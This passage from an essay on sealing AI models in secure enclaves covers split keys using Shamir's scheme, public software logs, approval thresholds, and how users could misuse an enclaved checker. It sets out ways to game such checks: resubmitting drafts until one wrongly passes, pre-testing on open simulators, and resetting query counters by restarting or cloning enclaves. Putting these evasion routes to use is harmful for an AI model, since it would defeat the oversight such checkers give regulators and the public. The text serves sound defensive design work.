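Sealing OSim-8B would be pointless because its base model and training data are public, so anyone could train it again. Sealed training makes sense only when the base model or some of the data is scarce, as with the Stanford interviews, and the developer then has to seal or destroy that scarce part too. The alternative is to delete every copy outside the enclave, but this requires trusting the developer to do it, as it did with Cambridge Analytica.

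Public logs are the most mature of these measures. Apple has one, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a publicly verifiable list of approved models, software and system prompts. But a log only exposes a bad update if somebody examines the software in time. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a phone may be using software that no outsider has inspected. A simulator's key server could instead withhold the key from any program that had been public for less than a month. Urgent security fixes would then need an exception, which a developer would be tempted to misuse.

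Splitting the key would take the decision away from the developer. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one other point on the line. Suppose the line is *y* = 42 + 7*x*, so the key is 42. The developer gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 49, a data protection regulator gets 56 at *x* = 2, and a university gets 63 at *x* = 3. The developer and the university can work out that the line rises by (63 − 49) ÷ 2 = 7 at each step, and that the key is 49 − 7 = 42. Any two parties can recover the key this way, but one alone cannot. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

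Requiring more parties to agree makes it less likely that a bad program is approved, but more likely that the simulator stays offline. Suppose each of the three parties has an independent 5% chance of approving a program it should have rejected. A bad program then gets through 0.7% of the time if any two can release the key, and about 0.01% of the time if all three must agree. But if each party also has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable when the enclave restarts, the simulator would stay offline after 14% of restarts if all three were required, and after 0.7% if two were enough. The chances would not be independent if, for example, the developer funded the university's research.

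Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers, but it presents this as early research. Google's pilot had a similar rule that both sides must approve the code, but it covered a single evaluation and Google still had its weights. No developer appears to have sealed a model so that the developer itself needs someone else's permission to run it. Few would volunteer to, since a lost key share or an uncooperative regulator could lock them out of their own product.

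### Misuse through the permitted interface

Even a perfect enclave can be misused through the queries its program allows. A lender that wants to tell a regulator the checker approved its letter could submit misleading drafts until one passes. If the checker wrongly passes one in 100 such drafts, and the drafts differ enough to count as independent tries, the lender will need 100 on average. The same calculation applies to a propagandist searching for the rare post that the checker rates as badly misleading.

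A cap on queries would reduce the risk. If each query has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* queries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a cap of 20 a day leaves an 18% chance each day.

| Daily cap | Chance of success in one day | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 78% |
| 20 | 18% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A query cap mainly slows manipulators down. It would hamper someone trying to exploit the previous day's news, but not a lender with a month to prepare a campaign. A customer with five accounts capped at 20 queries each gets 100 queries, so the developer also has to verify who its customers are. A manipulator can also test drafts on an open simulator first and submit only the promising ones. If that raises each query's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, at least one of 20 queries will succeed 88% of the time.

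The cap is also harder to enforce inside an enclave than on an ordinary server. An enclave typically loses everything in memory when it shuts down, which protects privacy but also resets the query counter. Whoever runs the machine could restart it every 20 queries, or run ten copies side by side. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses guarantees against both, known as state continuity and anti-cloning. A simpler fix would be for an independent party to keep the count and issue a fixed number of single-use tokens each day.

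Coarser answers help somewhat. With exact scores, a propagandist who tests 100 posts can pick the highest-scoring one. By the earlier formula, this gains an expected 1.25 percentage points over a random choice (with a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 1 point). If the enclave reveals only whether a post is in the most harmful tenth, the propagandist has to choose at random among about ten flagged posts, and the expected gain falls to 0.88 points. If it flags the more harmful half, the gain is 0.40 points. A yes-or-no answer also makes it harder to improve a draft step by step, since most small edits don't change the answer.

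Logging would catch some of this, but if the developer can read the log, the bank loses the privacy that made the enclave attractive. The program could instead compare drafts inside the enclave and release only an alert, such as "this account has submitted 60 versions of one letter". The MIRI post discusses enclaves for this sort of monitoring. Anthropic also mentions a possible future safeguard in which the model would run only if a safety classifier had approved the request. Either program would need rules for what counts as suspicious. Publishing those rules would let outsiders check them, but it would also show a manipulator how to stay just within them.

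All of these measures burden honest users. A bank that drafts a few letters a month would hardly notice a cap of 20 queries a day, but a company that wants to check every reply its chatbot gives could not work under it, because screening one day's million replies would take 137 years. Giving only a verdict also causes problems at this scale. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, it blocks 10,000 a day without showing which sentence triggered the flag. The chatbot then has to reword each blocked reply and try again, just as a manipulator would.

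The cap could be lifted safely if the enclave accepted queries only from another enclave running the approved chatbot. Attestation can verify this, which would stop staff from submitting their own drafts. A user could still ask the chatbot to repeat a draft word for word and see whether the reply came through, but this is slow and easy to spot, so the leak is probably acceptable for outsiders. The developer could get around the restriction more easily by approving a second program, with no cap, for its marketing department, unless someone else holds part of the key.
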